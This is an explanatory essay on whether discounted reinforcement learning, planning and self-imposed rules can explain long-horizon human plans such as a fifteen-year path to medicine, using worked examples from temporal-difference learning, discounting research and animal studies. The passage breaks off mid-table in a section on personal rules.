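# What motivates long-horizon human plans, and whether discounted reinforcement learning can explain them

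## What a theory of motivation must explain about a fifteen-year plan

Long-horizon plans pay off mainly years or decades after the first step. People train for professions, pay into pensions and start work that they may not live to see finished. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have asked what motivates people to begin such plans, and so have researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from reward and punishment. The question is hard because people also dislike waiting. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014), a review of 112 studies, gives a typical example: people tend to prefer $10 today to $15 in a month. Someone who gives up 50% more money to avoid a month's delay seems unlikely to begin years of medical training, yet enough people do to fill medical schools.

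Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a challenge in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025). The essay compares how people pursue goals with how some theorists expect powerful machines to pursue them. His example is an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in fifteen years and starts by taking a chemistry class. She has never been a doctor, so she cannot have learned to enrol from past rewards for being one. Something must therefore be motivating her when she signs up.

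Byrnes thinks it is obviously wrong to explain such a plan by saying that the brain runs the same sort of learning procedure as familiar AI programs, only with far more patience. He calls the setting for patience "clearly irrelevant" to the case. Whether he is right depends on what the procedure can do, and explaining that requires some vocabulary.

### Reward, value and prediction error

In this field, *reward* is a signal, a single number at each moment, that a learning system works to increase. In an animal, things like food, pain or another person's warmth set off this signal in the brain. Not everything a person would be glad to have is a reward in this sense. Lunch after the chemistry class rewards the student, but a medical licence may not, since evolution can hardly have prepared her brain to respond to one.

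The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t time steps from now. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 later rewards count for more. For a payoff fifteen years away to carry much weight, γ would have to be very close to 1. The student's return from enrolling includes the dull lectures and lost weekends as well as whatever the career brings her.

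A learning system cannot add up rewards that have not arrived, so it estimates them. A *value function*, V, is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a situation. Being a second-year medical student with good marks can have a high value even on a day that brings no reward.

*Temporal-difference learning* is a way to improve such estimates without waiting for the final outcome. It corrects the value of one moment by the reward received and the value of the next moment. The correction is proportional to the *prediction error*, the gap between what the system expected and what it found:

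δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student starts the week with V(now) = 10 and that γ = 0.99 per week. On Friday she gets a surprisingly good mark in chemistry. The mark itself carries no reward (r = 0), but it puts her in a situation worth 12. The error is 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 1.88. Her old estimate was too low, so learning raises it slightly, years before she meets a patient. Each comparison involves only two neighbouring moments, but *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that this is enough to link events far apart in time.

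Brains appear to do something similar. The activity of midbrain neurons that release dopamine closely resembles δ. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) rank the idea that dopamine signals this error among the most influential in neuroscience, but add that it has critics.

Byrnes is right that learning of this kind needs repetition. An *episode* is one bounded run of experience, such as a game of chess, after which a learning agent starts again. The road to medicine can be modelled as fifteen yearly stages, with every value starting at zero and a single reward at the end. In the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, the first episode changes only the value of the last stage, because each earlier stage led to one whose value was still zero. The second episode raises the value of the fourteenth stage, and so on backwards. Enrolling in chemistry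 would first gain value on the fifteenth episode, but the student gets only one. More patience would not help her, since even γ = 1 leaves the number of episodes unchanged. Faster versions of the method pass credit back over many stages at once, but they still need at least one episode that reached the reward.

Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward is called *credit assignment*. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* gives the example of a diner who must connect a restaurant on Broad Street with a right turn on Main, made several turns and several minutes earlier. Neuroscientists have not settled how the brain keeps track of even that delay. At 33 the student could look back and ask whether the chemistry class or a summer job in a hospital did more to make her a doctor, but at 18 she does not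 yet have that reward to trace back from.

*Model-based planning* avoids this problem because the planner chooses by simulating what actions would lead to, without having to try them first. People have told the student that medical schools require chemistry and train doctors, so she can run through the sequence in her head. Story and colleagues contrast this with model-free valuation, the basis of habit, which stores one number for each action in each situation, learned slowly from past outcomes. In their example, a dieter in front of a biscuit tin has eaten many biscuits but has never experienced the benefits of losing weight, so habit gives a value to eating and none to abstaining. A dieter who plans can still take the weight loss into account, using general knowledge alone.

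Becoming a doctor resembles the weight loss example. The student has never been a doctor, so habit cannot explain why she enrols for the sake of medicine, though planning still might. But planning by simulating a future requires assigning some value to the point where the simulation ends, and knowing how to get to medical school does not explain why being a doctor should have a high value.

### Two curves for delay

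The discount factor γ describes *exponential discounting*, which multiplies a reward's weight by γᵗ after a delay of t days, so each extra day reduces it by the same proportion. *Hyperbolic discounting* multiplies the weight by 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness, so the weight falls proportionally faster over short delays than over long ones.

The difference shows when a person looks at the same choice twice. Say that a party is worth 6 to the student on the night, and that staying in to study brings an exam result worth 10 three days later. These are the weights under each curve, again with invented settings:

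| | Party, a week ahead | Exam result, a week ahead | Party, on the night | Exam result, on the night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 per day | 2.87 | 3.49 | 6 | 7.29 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 per day | 0.75 | 0.91 | 6 | 2.5 |

If the student discounts exponentially, the exam result's discounted value exceeds the party's by the same ratio at both times, so she stays in. If she discounts hyperbolically, she plans to study but then goes out. Economists call this a preference reversal, and it could happen on any of the thousands of evenings in a fifteen-year plan.

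It is less certain that people reverse in this way than the popularity of the hyperbolic curve suggests. Story and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Ainslie and Haendel asked people on a Monday to choose between a smaller sum on Friday and a larger one the following Monday, then offered them the choice again on the Friday. Most commonly, people preferred the larger sum in advance and the smaller one once it was available immediately. Sayman and Öncüler later used a similar design and found the opposite. Read and colleagues followed people over several weeks with real money and found that switches towards the sooner sum were not significantly more common than switches away from it, even though the same people's choices at a single sitting fitted the hyperbolic curve. Cravings and cues may account for many everyday reversals. In the biscuit example, habit and planning both discount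 exponentially at the same rate, but the dieter still gives in when the tin appears because the sight of it triggers old habits.

Either curve may also fit people's choices without describing the mental process that produces them. The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats hyperbolic discounting as a basic principle of choice, but Story and colleagues doubt that discounting is a universal mechanism, and their evidence is fairly strong. In one study they review, people's discount rates for money, health and holidays correlated at only 0.25 on average. In most studies of hypothetical illness, between 3 and 10 per cent of people would rather fall ill sooner than later. Neither result would make much sense if each person applied one discount factor to everything. Someone who chooses $10 today over a larger sum later may therefore be a better prospect for medical school than that choice suggests.

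### Three questions that look like one

Much of the disagreement about long plans comes from treating three questions as one: why a distant outcome affects a choice today at all, how a person learns which steps lead to it, and what sustains their effort in the meantime.

A person can do well on one of these counts and poorly on another. A teenager may long to be a doctor but not know that medical schools ask for chemistry. A careers adviser may know the route into many professions without wanting to enter any of them. A student with both the wish and the knowledge can still stop going to lectures. And someone who loves chemistry for its own sake may do well in the class with no interest in patients, so a finding that good students enjoy their work would not show why they chose medicine.

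Byrnes conflates the questions in his challenge. The student has never been a doctor, which limits what she can have learned from experience. He concludes that the discount factor is irrelevant, but that does not follow. If she plans by simulation, the career she imagines is still fifteen years away, and how much it matters to her compared with tonight's party may well depend on how steeply she discounts it.

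His other claim, that something must motivate her now, could mean only that some process in her brain today has to incline her towards the class. Nobody denies that, and a value she works out this morning from an imagined future would be enough. The stronger reading is that a reward has to arrive today. Byrnes thinks that in practice one almost always does, but he gives a looser rule in a comment below the essay. When a person wants to do something, he writes, either the act has a history of coming within a second or so before a reward, or the person does it as a means to an end consciously in mind. His example of a means is getting into the car to go to a restaurant while thinking of the food.

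A student who thinks of medicine while she fills in the enrolment form would satisfy that rule even if she received no reward that day. But unlike the driver, who has eaten good food before, she has never practised medicine. So the hard part of the challenge is explaining why the imagined goal motivates her. Both sides agree that the brain learns from reward, since Byrnes himself counts all human motivation as reinforcement learning in a broad sense.

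### Four answers

The standard answer from reinforcement learning, and the closest to the framework of Story and colleagues, is that learned value and foresight are enough. The student imagines where the class leads, and the value of that outcome carries back to the class. Ainslie holds that people who discount hyperbolically stick to long plans by making rules for themselves, so that skipping one lecture puts the whole resolution at risk. Byrnes credits what he calls Approval Reward, an innate reward we get when others think well of us or when we imagine that they would. A fourth explanation is that the plan itself produces rewards along the way. One reader of Byrnes's essay proposed a sense of progress towards a goal, and the economist George Loewenstein argued that anticipation is an experience in its own right, which is why many people choose to get an unavoidable pain over with.

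These answers can be combined, and their defenders mostly accept that. The reader who proposed progress as an answer mentioned ageing parents who had taken up exercise partly for their child's approval and partly because they had come to think it worthwhile. Byrnes agreed that approval is one innate drive among dozens and that others can also support a plan. For example, a hungry man may drive for an hour to get food he is embarrassed to be buying. But that trip is short and ends in a meal, and a drive that can sustain it may fade long before the end of medical school.

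## The case that learned value and foresight are enough

On the standard account, a student can spend fifteen years becoming a doctor without a special drive to keep her going. She needs three things, and the easiest to account for is a discount factor that gives a distant career some weight. She also needs a way to work out that studying chemistry leads to that career, and she has to value the career itself.

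### How far a discount factor reaches

How far ahead an agent looks depends on both its discount factor, γ, and how long each step lasts. Researchers often treat 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps an agent looks ahead, because a reward at that distance keeps only about 37% of its weight. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of γ = 0.99, which yields 100 steps. If each step lasts one second, that is less than two minutes. To look ahead fifteen years, or about 473 million seconds, the agent would need a γ only about 2 billionths below 1.

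That patience seems superhuman mostly because it is expressed in one-second steps. Suppose a person multiplies a reward's weight by 0.95 for every year of delay, so that a reward fifteen years away keeps 46% of its weight. Her discount factor per second is only 1.6 billionths below 1, but she would lock up her savings for a little over 5% interest a year. Whether real people are that patient has to be measured, but the mathematics allows it.

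Engineers still tend to avoid discount factors very close to 1 because they make learning unstable. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated robot three tasks, including visiting fifteen zones as quickly as possible, with up to 2,000 steps to finish. At γ = 0.99, a common choice for this simulator, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its weight, so the second half of the task hardly affects what the robot does at the start. Yet PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, did worse on all three tasks without discounting.

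Undiscounted training had trouble because its returns were noisy. An undiscounted sum over 2,000 steps includes the randomness of every step, and the spread of returns from the same starting point grew drastically with the length of the run. Li and colleagues then had the algorithm estimate this spread as well as the average return, and adjust its values more cautiously where the spread was wide. With that change, undiscounted training eventually matched or beat discounted training on every task, though it generally needed more steps to do so.

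Budiono's blog post *Is temporal discounting all you need?* (2022) illustrates the noise in assigning credit with a student who has a quiz every Friday. Her mark depends on how much she studies, but if she credits her studying with every reward that follows it that week, she includes her enjoyment of Thursday's dinner. Discounting reduces this noise by using closeness in time as a stand-in for cause. That works for a game like *Space Invaders*, where a shot hits or misses within moments, but it works badly for medical training, because most of the student's rewards over the next decade will have nothing to do with the chemistry she studies.

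### Five stages and one career

Even a learner that doesn't discount future rewards has to propagate the value of the career back to the chemistry class. Suppose the path to medicine has five stages of three years each, with a single reward of 100 in the last stage and a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per stage (about 0.965 per year). Once learning is complete, each stage is worth 0.9 times as much as the next. The table shows how one-step temporal-difference learning reaches these values if they all start at zero and each update corrects the full error.

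| Careers completed | School science | First degree | Medical school | Hospital training | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 72.9 | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 72.9 | 81 | 90 | 100 |

The table makes learning look faster than it usually is, because it assumes that the learner closes the whole gap each time. Learning algorithms usually close only part of it, to avoid overreacting to chance. If the learner closed half the gap each time, five complete careers would bring the value of school science to about 2 instead of 65.6. The learner also has no reason to choose medicine at the start, when every value is zero. If each stage offered two options and only one led to the next stage, a learner choosing at random would complete the route once in 32 attempts on average.

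Under the best-known form of the dopamine theory, brains learn sequences of actions entirely by reinforcement and chaining, without searching through possible futures. In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, Daw finds this surprising for one of the most successful theories of how brains choose.

A student who can search does not need the table. Her teachers have told her which stages follow which, so before she attends a single class she can start from the 100 at the end and multiply by 0.9 four times to get 65.6. She could also imagine the whole career five times in an afternoon and apply the temporal-difference rule to what she imagined, which would give her the bottom row of the table. The rule needs repetitions, but the arithmetic is the same for imagined repetitions as for real ones.

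Once she plans in this way, the discount factor γ, which Byrnes dismisses, can again decide whether she becomes a doctor. Suppose she could instead take a job that brings a reward of 12 in each of the five stages. At γ = 0.9, the job is worth 49.1 to her and medicine 65.6, so she enrols. At γ = 0.7, the job is worth 33.3 and medicine only 24, so she takes the job.

### Planning in large steps

Searching through possible futures takes a lot of computation. Daw and Dayan (2014), in *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation*, call it largely a truism that people and other animals build models of their surroundings and use them for prediction and control, but add that reasoning with such models poses severe computational challenges. If the student chose among ten options every day for fifteen years, the number of possible sequences would have more than 5,000 digits. With ten options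 at each of five stages, there are only 100,000, and she can dismiss most of those at a glance.

In reinforcement learning, a *temporally extended action* is a course of behaviour that the agent treats as a single choice, such as "finish medical school". If it lasts n steps, its value is the discounted reward collected on the way plus γⁿ times the value of the state where it ends. A student can therefore compare medical school with law school without planning what she will do each day. Extended actions also help a learner that has no model of its environment, because it has to pass value estimates back over five steps rather than several thousand days.

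Choosing those steps has proved hard to automate. A hierarchy that Li and colleagues designed by hand for their robot's task performed significantly better than standard methods, but general-purpose hierarchical algorithms, which have to find their own subgoals, did not.

In one task, each zone had its own deadline. The robot with the hand-designed hierarchy earned more total reward than an agent trained at γ = 0.99, but less when rewards were discounted by that same factor. The discounted agent had learned to maximize its objective well enough, but that objective was wrong for a long task.

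People rarely have to invent the stages of a long plan. Schools and medical boards have divided medical training into years, exams and licences, and they publish the requirements for each. The student, like the robot with the hand-designed hierarchy, is given the stages. This may be part of why plans to enter an established profession are so common, though it would not explain how anyone plans a career nobody has had before.

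### Where the value of being a doctor comes from

The student's calculation starts from a reward of 100 for practising medicine, but the source of that number is so far unexplained. The usual explanation in reinforcement learning is *generalisation*. A value function can estimate the value of a new situation from features it shares with familiar ones, as a chess program does when it evaluates a new position.

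Suppose the student has learned the value of five things from years of smaller experiences, such as fixing a friend's bicycle and staying up late for exams. Solving a puzzle someone cares about is worth 30, being thanked for help 30, financial security 25, other people's respect 30 and sleepless nights −15. She pictures being a doctor as a combination of all five, which adds up to 100.

She can also learn by watching other people. If she has seen her aunt come home exhausted but cheerful from a hospital shift, she knows something about the job that she could not have learned from her own rewards. Budiono argues that this sort of knowledge gives people their advantage over simple learning programs. In his example, the owner of a new puppy comes home to find a pair of running shoes in tatters, buys the puppy a chew toy and never has the problem again. A learner without general knowledge of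 puppies might try vacuuming the carpets first.

By 18 the student has also carried out many shorter plans. She has sat hundreds of tests and perhaps learned an instrument, and each time she experienced the whole sequence from effort to result. That repetition could have taught her that dull work now tends to be rewarded later, and she can apply the lesson to a plan fifty times as long. This is a bold extrapolation, but anyone making a first long plan has only shorter ones to extrapolate from.

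If people generalise in this way, we would expect them to make particular mistakes. They would overrate careers whose attractive features are easy to picture and underrate the paperwork, and some would discover after ten years of training that they dislike the job. Most readers will know someone this has happened to.

A more serious difficulty is that we can explain any plan by assigning its goal a high enough value. If a student becomes a doctor, we can say she valued that goal at 100, and if she drops out, we can say she valued it less. The account has definite content only when it specifies which earlier rewards gave the goal its value, and then it may differ from Byrnes's view less than it first appears to. Part of the value the student placed on becoming a doctor came from other people's respect. If most of it did, Byrnes would be right about what motivates her, and the standard account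 would still be right about how that motivation carries over to attending chemistry class.

### Credit through memory

Learning from experience can also link an action to a much later reward if the agent remembers what it did. Hung and colleagues tested this with a task where an agent starts in a room with a key, spends some time collecting apples, and then reaches a locked door with a reward behind it. Picking up the key brings no immediate reward. When the reward from apples varied little between runs, even a simple agent with γ = 1 learned to take the key. As the apple reward varied more, the agent learned less, because the random variation obscured the difference that the key made. The Thursday dinner causes the same problem for Budiono's student.

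Their method, *temporal value transport*, uses the agent's memory to skip over the apples. At the door, the agent has to predict whether a reward is coming, and it learns to do so by retrieving its memory of the room with the key. A strong enough retrieval triggers an extra step. The method takes the value predicted at the door and adds it to what the agent received at the remembered moment, so that the target for learning there becomes

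r(t₁) + γV(t₁ + 1) + αV(t₃)

where t₁ is the moment at the key, t₃ the moment at the door, and α a separate discount for the jump. The agent then learns as though picking up the key had itself paid. The method leaves out memories more recent than 1/(1 − γ) steps, since ordinary learning already covers that range.

At first the agent picked up the key by accident in a small fraction of runs, which was enough for learning to start. It learned to pick up the key reliably, while the comparison agents did not. Hung and colleagues then made the task longer. The key now opened a door that hid a coloured square, and after a second round of apples the agent had to choose the matching square to earn its reward. Again, only the agent with the new method learned the whole sequence. Its value estimates rose at the key and again at the door, so it had in effect found two subgoals without being told what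 they were.

Value transport can wrongly credit an earlier action when the agent recalls an irrelevant memory. On one of the ordinary tasks that Hung and colleagues tested, the agent did slightly worse with value transport than without it. They also concede that the method learns slowly, whereas people can sometimes spot a causal link across a long interval immediately, though not always correctly. They expect a full explanation of human far-sightedness to involve planning, abstract reasoning, lasting commitments and language.

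Value transport is even more clearly limited in the student's case, because it can only carry back a value that the agent has learned to predict. By the time she had learned to predict it, she would no longer need the help. But people talk about their careers, so what she remembers by then could be very useful to a younger cousin, who can plan from credit assignment that someone else has already done.

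### Many horizons at once

An agent need not settle on one discount factor. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, start from an integral that averages exponential discounting over every γ between 0 and 1:

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

The right-hand side is the hyperbolic curve, so a group of learners, each discounting exponentially at its own rate, can jointly discount hyperbolically. With k = 1, a reward's weight falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 over the first three steps. Fedus and colleagues approximated this with a single neural network that learned values for a limited set of discount factors and took a weighted sum of them. Each part of the network still learned by the usual temporal-difference rule.

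Hyperbolic discounting can make sense for an agent that does not know how much risk it faces, if γ is read as a chance of survival. An agent that faces a 10% risk of disaster between stages but does not otherwise discount will value the first stage of the medical career at 65.6, the same as an agent with γ = 0.9 and no risk. Peter Sozou, whose result Fedus and colleagues build on, showed that an agent should discount exponentially when the risk is known and constant. If the agent does not know the risk, and its beliefs about it follow a particular distribution with mean k, it should instead use the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt).

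Uncertainty about the risk favours long plans. If the student were sure that the risk was 10% per year, a reward fifteen years away would keep 22% of its weight. If 10% were only her average estimate, the reward would keep 40%, because the true risk might be much lower, in which case the reward would probably arrive. At forty years the figures are 2% and 20%. The hyperbolic curve leaves far more weight on the career at long delays, although it has a bad reputation because it can lead a student to go to the party.

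Her estimate of the risk should also fall the longer she goes without disaster, as Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. Under the assumptions behind the hyperbolic curve, a student who began by expecting a 10% yearly risk would expect only 5% after ten uneventful years. The paper uses this result to work out the best course of action for a planner with a model of its world and almost any discount curve.

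Fedus and colleagues tested their agent in a simple world where longer paths led to larger rewards but carried an unknown risk of death. The agent's average squared error in valuing the paths was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor they list. But they had given the agent the distribution of the risks. When its estimate of the average risk was half the true figure, its error rose to 0.814, worse than that of a well-chosen single factor.

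The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 Atari video games. In a control experiment, an agent that learned values at many horizons but acted on a single discount factor did nearly as well. The benefit therefore came mainly from learning about several horizons, which seems to help the network represent the game better. How the agent weighed delay when it acted made little difference.

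The hyperbolic agent also does not behave quite like a person who discounts hyperbolically. Schultheis and colleagues point out that its values and policy stay fixed over time, so it cannot model preference reversals, such as planning to study and then going to a party instead. Every part of the network learns from repeated experience, so using many horizons doesn't help someone who has only one career.

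### When looking less far ahead works better

In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Samiei, Precup and Masset found that the best choice for an agent with several horizons depended on the task and was not always the longest. In a small grid world, an agent collecting 40 scattered items did best with horizons of 16 or 32 steps. When there were small scattered prizes and a large one that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

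One example shows that an agent that looks a little way ahead can do worse than one that does not look ahead at all. The agent can either take 10 points at once or receive nothing at first, then gain 50 points, then lose 50. An impatient agent takes the 10, and so does a patient one. An agent with γ = 0.5 chooses the second option, even though the gain and loss cancel out, because it gives the loss only half as much weight as the gain.

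Samiei and colleagues therefore had an agent learn values at several horizons and gradually adjust how much it relied on each in a given situation. On three tasks in a row, it earned between 36 and 40 of the 40 available points. It won the large prize in every run of the last task, but in five runs it relied more on discount factors that did worse when used alone. The worlds were small, and the agent stored a separate value for each situation and action, so it is too early to say how well the idea will work for something as complicated as a career.

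A short horizon can also protect a planner whose model is poor. Suppose the student believes she is certain to get from each stage of her training to the next, when her chance is actually 80% each time. If she does not discount at all, she values the first stage at 100. Its true value is 0.8⁴ × 100, or about 41, so she would be wrong to turn down an apprenticeship worth 60 today. With the same false beliefs but γ = 0.8, she would value the first stage at about 41 and take the apprenticeship, because discounting would make up for the risk she had failed to notice.

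Errors in a model also build up the further ahead it predicts. A model that predicts the next step correctly 90% of the time will get fifteen steps in a row right only about 21% of the time. A planner who uses such a model to compare many long plans is likely to choose one that looks good because of the model's errors.

This suggests that it makes sense to plan further ahead on well-known routes than on new ones. Thousands of people have become doctors before the student, so her beliefs about the order of the stages and the odds of passing them can be fairly accurate. Someone starting an unfamiliar kind of business may do better to plan two years ahead and then reassess. Neither of them can easily look up how much their own tastes will change in fifteen years.

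### How much foresight do animals need?

The standard account relies on learned value and foresight, and experiments with animals show how much learned value can explain without foresight. In a study by Mulcahy and Call, orangutans and bonobos chose a tool, left the room and came back up to 14 hours later to use it. In a study by Kabadayi and Osvath, ravens chose a stone or a bottle cap that they could later exchange for good food, and in some tests they passed over a small treat to do so. Both teams took their results as evidence of flexible planning. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) asked whether a simulated animal with no foresight would have done the same.

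His model has two kinds of memory. One holds v, the value of doing a particular thing on seeing a particular object, and the other holds w, the value of the object itself. After each action the animal updates both:

Δv = α(u + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u + w′ − w)

Here u is the inborn value of whatever the animal meets next, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate. The second line is temporal-difference learning with γ = 1. Lind set u = 6 for the good food and α = 0.2. Ignoring a small penalty he attached to each action, the first successful training trial would raise the value of the feeding apparatus to 1.2 and leave the tool's value at zero. The second would raise the tool's value to 0.24. Value spreads backwards slowly here, as in the five-stage career, but the ravens had 35 training trials with the bottle cap, and the chain is only two actions long.

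Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure. They chose the useful objects far more often than chance, and the simulated ravens outdid the simulated apes, as the real ones had. The simulated animals also learned to refuse the small treat, because they had learned to value the bottle cap more. The hours of waiting made little difference, since an animal does not forget a tool's learned value overnight. When Lind removed the second memory, which let objects gain value of their own, the simulated animals failed and increasingly chose the treat.

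The simulations did not fully match the animals' behavior. The simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones, perhaps because the real birds had grown up around people and objects. In a final test, the apes got food for bringing the right tool back and did not have to use it. The two apes that took part brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation. Lind claims only that one cannot rule out associative learning as the whole explanation. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, agrees at least that the raven study does not demonstrate planning.

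Crows provide the best objection. If an animal picks whichever tool has brought it the most food, it should pick the same one whatever the next task is. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) trained crows to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own apparatus. Each crow saw one apparatus with food in it. Five minutes later it chose among five objects in another compartment, and ten minutes after that it could return to the apparatus. The birds had practised this sequence only with the stick, so the stick had been rewarded most often, but the test required the stone or the hook.

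Three of the four crows chose the right tool in 7, 7 and 9 of 10 trials, and the fourth did so in 3. Guessing would have given about 2. Lind's model has no obvious way to produce this result, because the right choice depended on an apparatus the bird could no longer see. Still, a crow that remembered the apparatus might choose the right tool simply because the two had gone together in training, without imagining the next ten minutes. Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is an unlikely explanation but do not rule it out completely, and they tested only four birds.

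They also cite an experiment with children that supports Lind's case against the earlier studies. The children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they had reason to like, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random even though they remembered the problem. So a child, or a raven, could pass the usual test by taking the object it likes best.

Lind states that his simulated animals cannot imagine different outcomes. He also leaves out jays and other birds that store food, whose behaviour may depend on specialised instincts. Every animal in these studies had already eaten the food it was working for, which is a more important limit when applying the model to a human career. The model could explain how a medical student comes to find the library worthwhile after enough good exam results, but not why she enrolled in medical school.

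### What Byrnes's challenge rules out

Byrnes's example refutes the theory he was arguing against, which relies on repeated episodes and a discount factor close to 1. Adding temporal value transport or learning at many horizons does not fix that theory, because both also start from rewards the agent has already had.

The example does not apply to a planner who learns the route from other people and judges the destination by its familiar parts. Such a planner needs a reasonably high discount factor, but 0.95 a year would be enough.

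Learned value and foresight can explain why the student signed up for chemistry, but it is less clear how they explain why she is still studying on a Friday night three years later. Working through a fifteen-year plan takes effort, and she will not do it again every evening. When she is tired she will fall back on her habits, which have been shaped far more by parties than by medicine.

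## The case that people hold themselves to plans by rules and resolutions

A student can have good reasons to become a doctor and still go out every Friday instead of studying. One explanation of why people finish long plans anyway is that they hold themselves to those plans. Some use contracts or locked savings accounts, but many make rules that nobody else enforces.

### Why the best plan changes

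People need to bind themselves because a plan can stop looking best even when nothing unexpected happens. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked this out for a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time. At time τ, the person chooses the path C(t) that maximizes

Φ = ∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far off that date is. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on his birthday, September 26. If he values it highly because it is his birthday, it matters as much to him in March as in August, but if he weights it by how near it is, it matters more as the day approaches.

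The weights shift as τ advances. Strotz proved that the person will keep choosing the original plan only if λ falls by the same proportion for every unit of delay, which is exponential discounting. Under exponential discounting, someone dividing spending between 1957 and 1958 will make the same division in 1957 as in 1956.

Hyperbolic discounting breaks this rule. Say that the student's friends take a trip every spring, which she values at 60. If she stays behind to revise, she gets an exam result worth 100, but it arrives 100 days after the trip. If she weights rewards by 1/(1 + kt), with k = 0.01 per day, the two compare as follows:

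| Days until the trip | Trip | Exam result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 25 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 60 | 50 |

Fifty days before the trip, the student drops her plan to stay and revise. An exponential discounter whose weights also halve every 100 days would never have made that plan, because she would always value the exam result five-sixths as much as the trip. People followed over time have not reliably reversed their preferences in this way (the results of Ainslie, Read and others are mixed), so the problem may be smaller than the hyperbolic curve implies.

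### A steep start and a long tail

The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first but has a long tail. At k = 0.01 per day, a reward 100 days away has half the weight of an immediate one, and a reward fifteen years away still has about 1.8%. With an exponential curve that matches it at 100 days, the weight at fifteen years is about 3 parts in 10¹⁷. From year fifteen to year sixteen, the hyperbolic weight falls by 6% and the exponential weight by 92%.

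The student could therefore choose $100 today over $190 in 100 days and still care about the career she will have at 33. Choice experiments that find people are impatient over weeks don't show that those people are indifferent to the distant future, unless we assume they discount exponentially.

A weight of 1.8% is still small. Even if she were certain to lose the career by going to tonight's party, the career would have to be worth about 56 times as much to her as the party to outweigh it. She almost certainly won't lose the career over one party, so the tail alone will rarely keep her at home.

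The hyperbola's tail may also attract people to bad plans. The forum post *Hyperbolic Discounting and Pascal's Mugging* describes an entrepreneur who has to complete five tasks, each with a 50% chance of success. Her true chance of completing them all is about 3%, and a hyperbola that falls with the number of tasks can be set to match this. With ten tasks, the same hyperbola gives 1.6%, but her true chance is 0.1%. The post has no data on real entrepreneurs, but it suggests why an impatient person might still pursue an unlikely, distant goal such as becoming a rock star.

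### Tying one's own hands

According to Strotz, a person who notices the inconsistency can respond in two ways. One is *precommitment*, removing a future option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He also cites Christmas savings clubs and joining the army, which he calls the supreme device open to most people. In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) add the example of gambling machines that require players to set a spending limit before they start.

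Medical training includes some precommitment, since a student with large loans can't easily afford to quit. But nobody can force her to keep studying for fifteen years, and she might not want them to. Strotz thought people would precommit far more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities.

The other response, which Strotz calls consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow. In his solution, the person acts like an exponential discounter whose constant rate is the true curve's initial rate of decline. A hyperbola with k = 0.01 initially falls 1% a day, and at that constant rate a reward fifteen years away keeps about 2 parts in 10²⁴ of its weight. If this result carried over from spending a fixed stock to choosing a career, the student would plan consistently but never enrol in medical school.

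Strotz supposed that most of us are born overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure train us to discount at a constant rate. He thought poorer people often missed this training and pointed to their spending after pay-day. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) cites ethnographic research that makes this doubtful. It found that poor households were especially likely to budget by earmarking money, for example by keeping money for rent and money for school supplies in separate envelopes.

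Anyone can take money out of the wrong envelope, so the harder question is why people would leave it there. Bénabou and Tirole ask the same about New York cab drivers, many of whom, in one study, seemed to work until they reached a daily earnings target. What keeps a tired driver working toward the target on a slow night, when he is alone in his cab?

### Making each choice a precedent

Ainslie answers that the driver has more than one night's earnings at stake. In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, Ainslie (2009) claims that foresight and hyperbolic discounting are enough to explain how people learn higher mental processes. His account of *personal rules* applies these two ideas to temptation.

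On the day of the trip, the student prefers it to the exam result by 60 to 50. But she knows that she will face the same choice next spring, and she isn't sure what she will do then. Her best evidence is what she has done before. If she goes this year, she can expect to go in later years too, and if she stays, she can expect to keep staying. She therefore treats today's choice as a precedent, and compares a whole series of trips with a whole series of exam results:

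| | This spring | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 60 | 12.90 | 7.23 | 5.02 | 85.15 |
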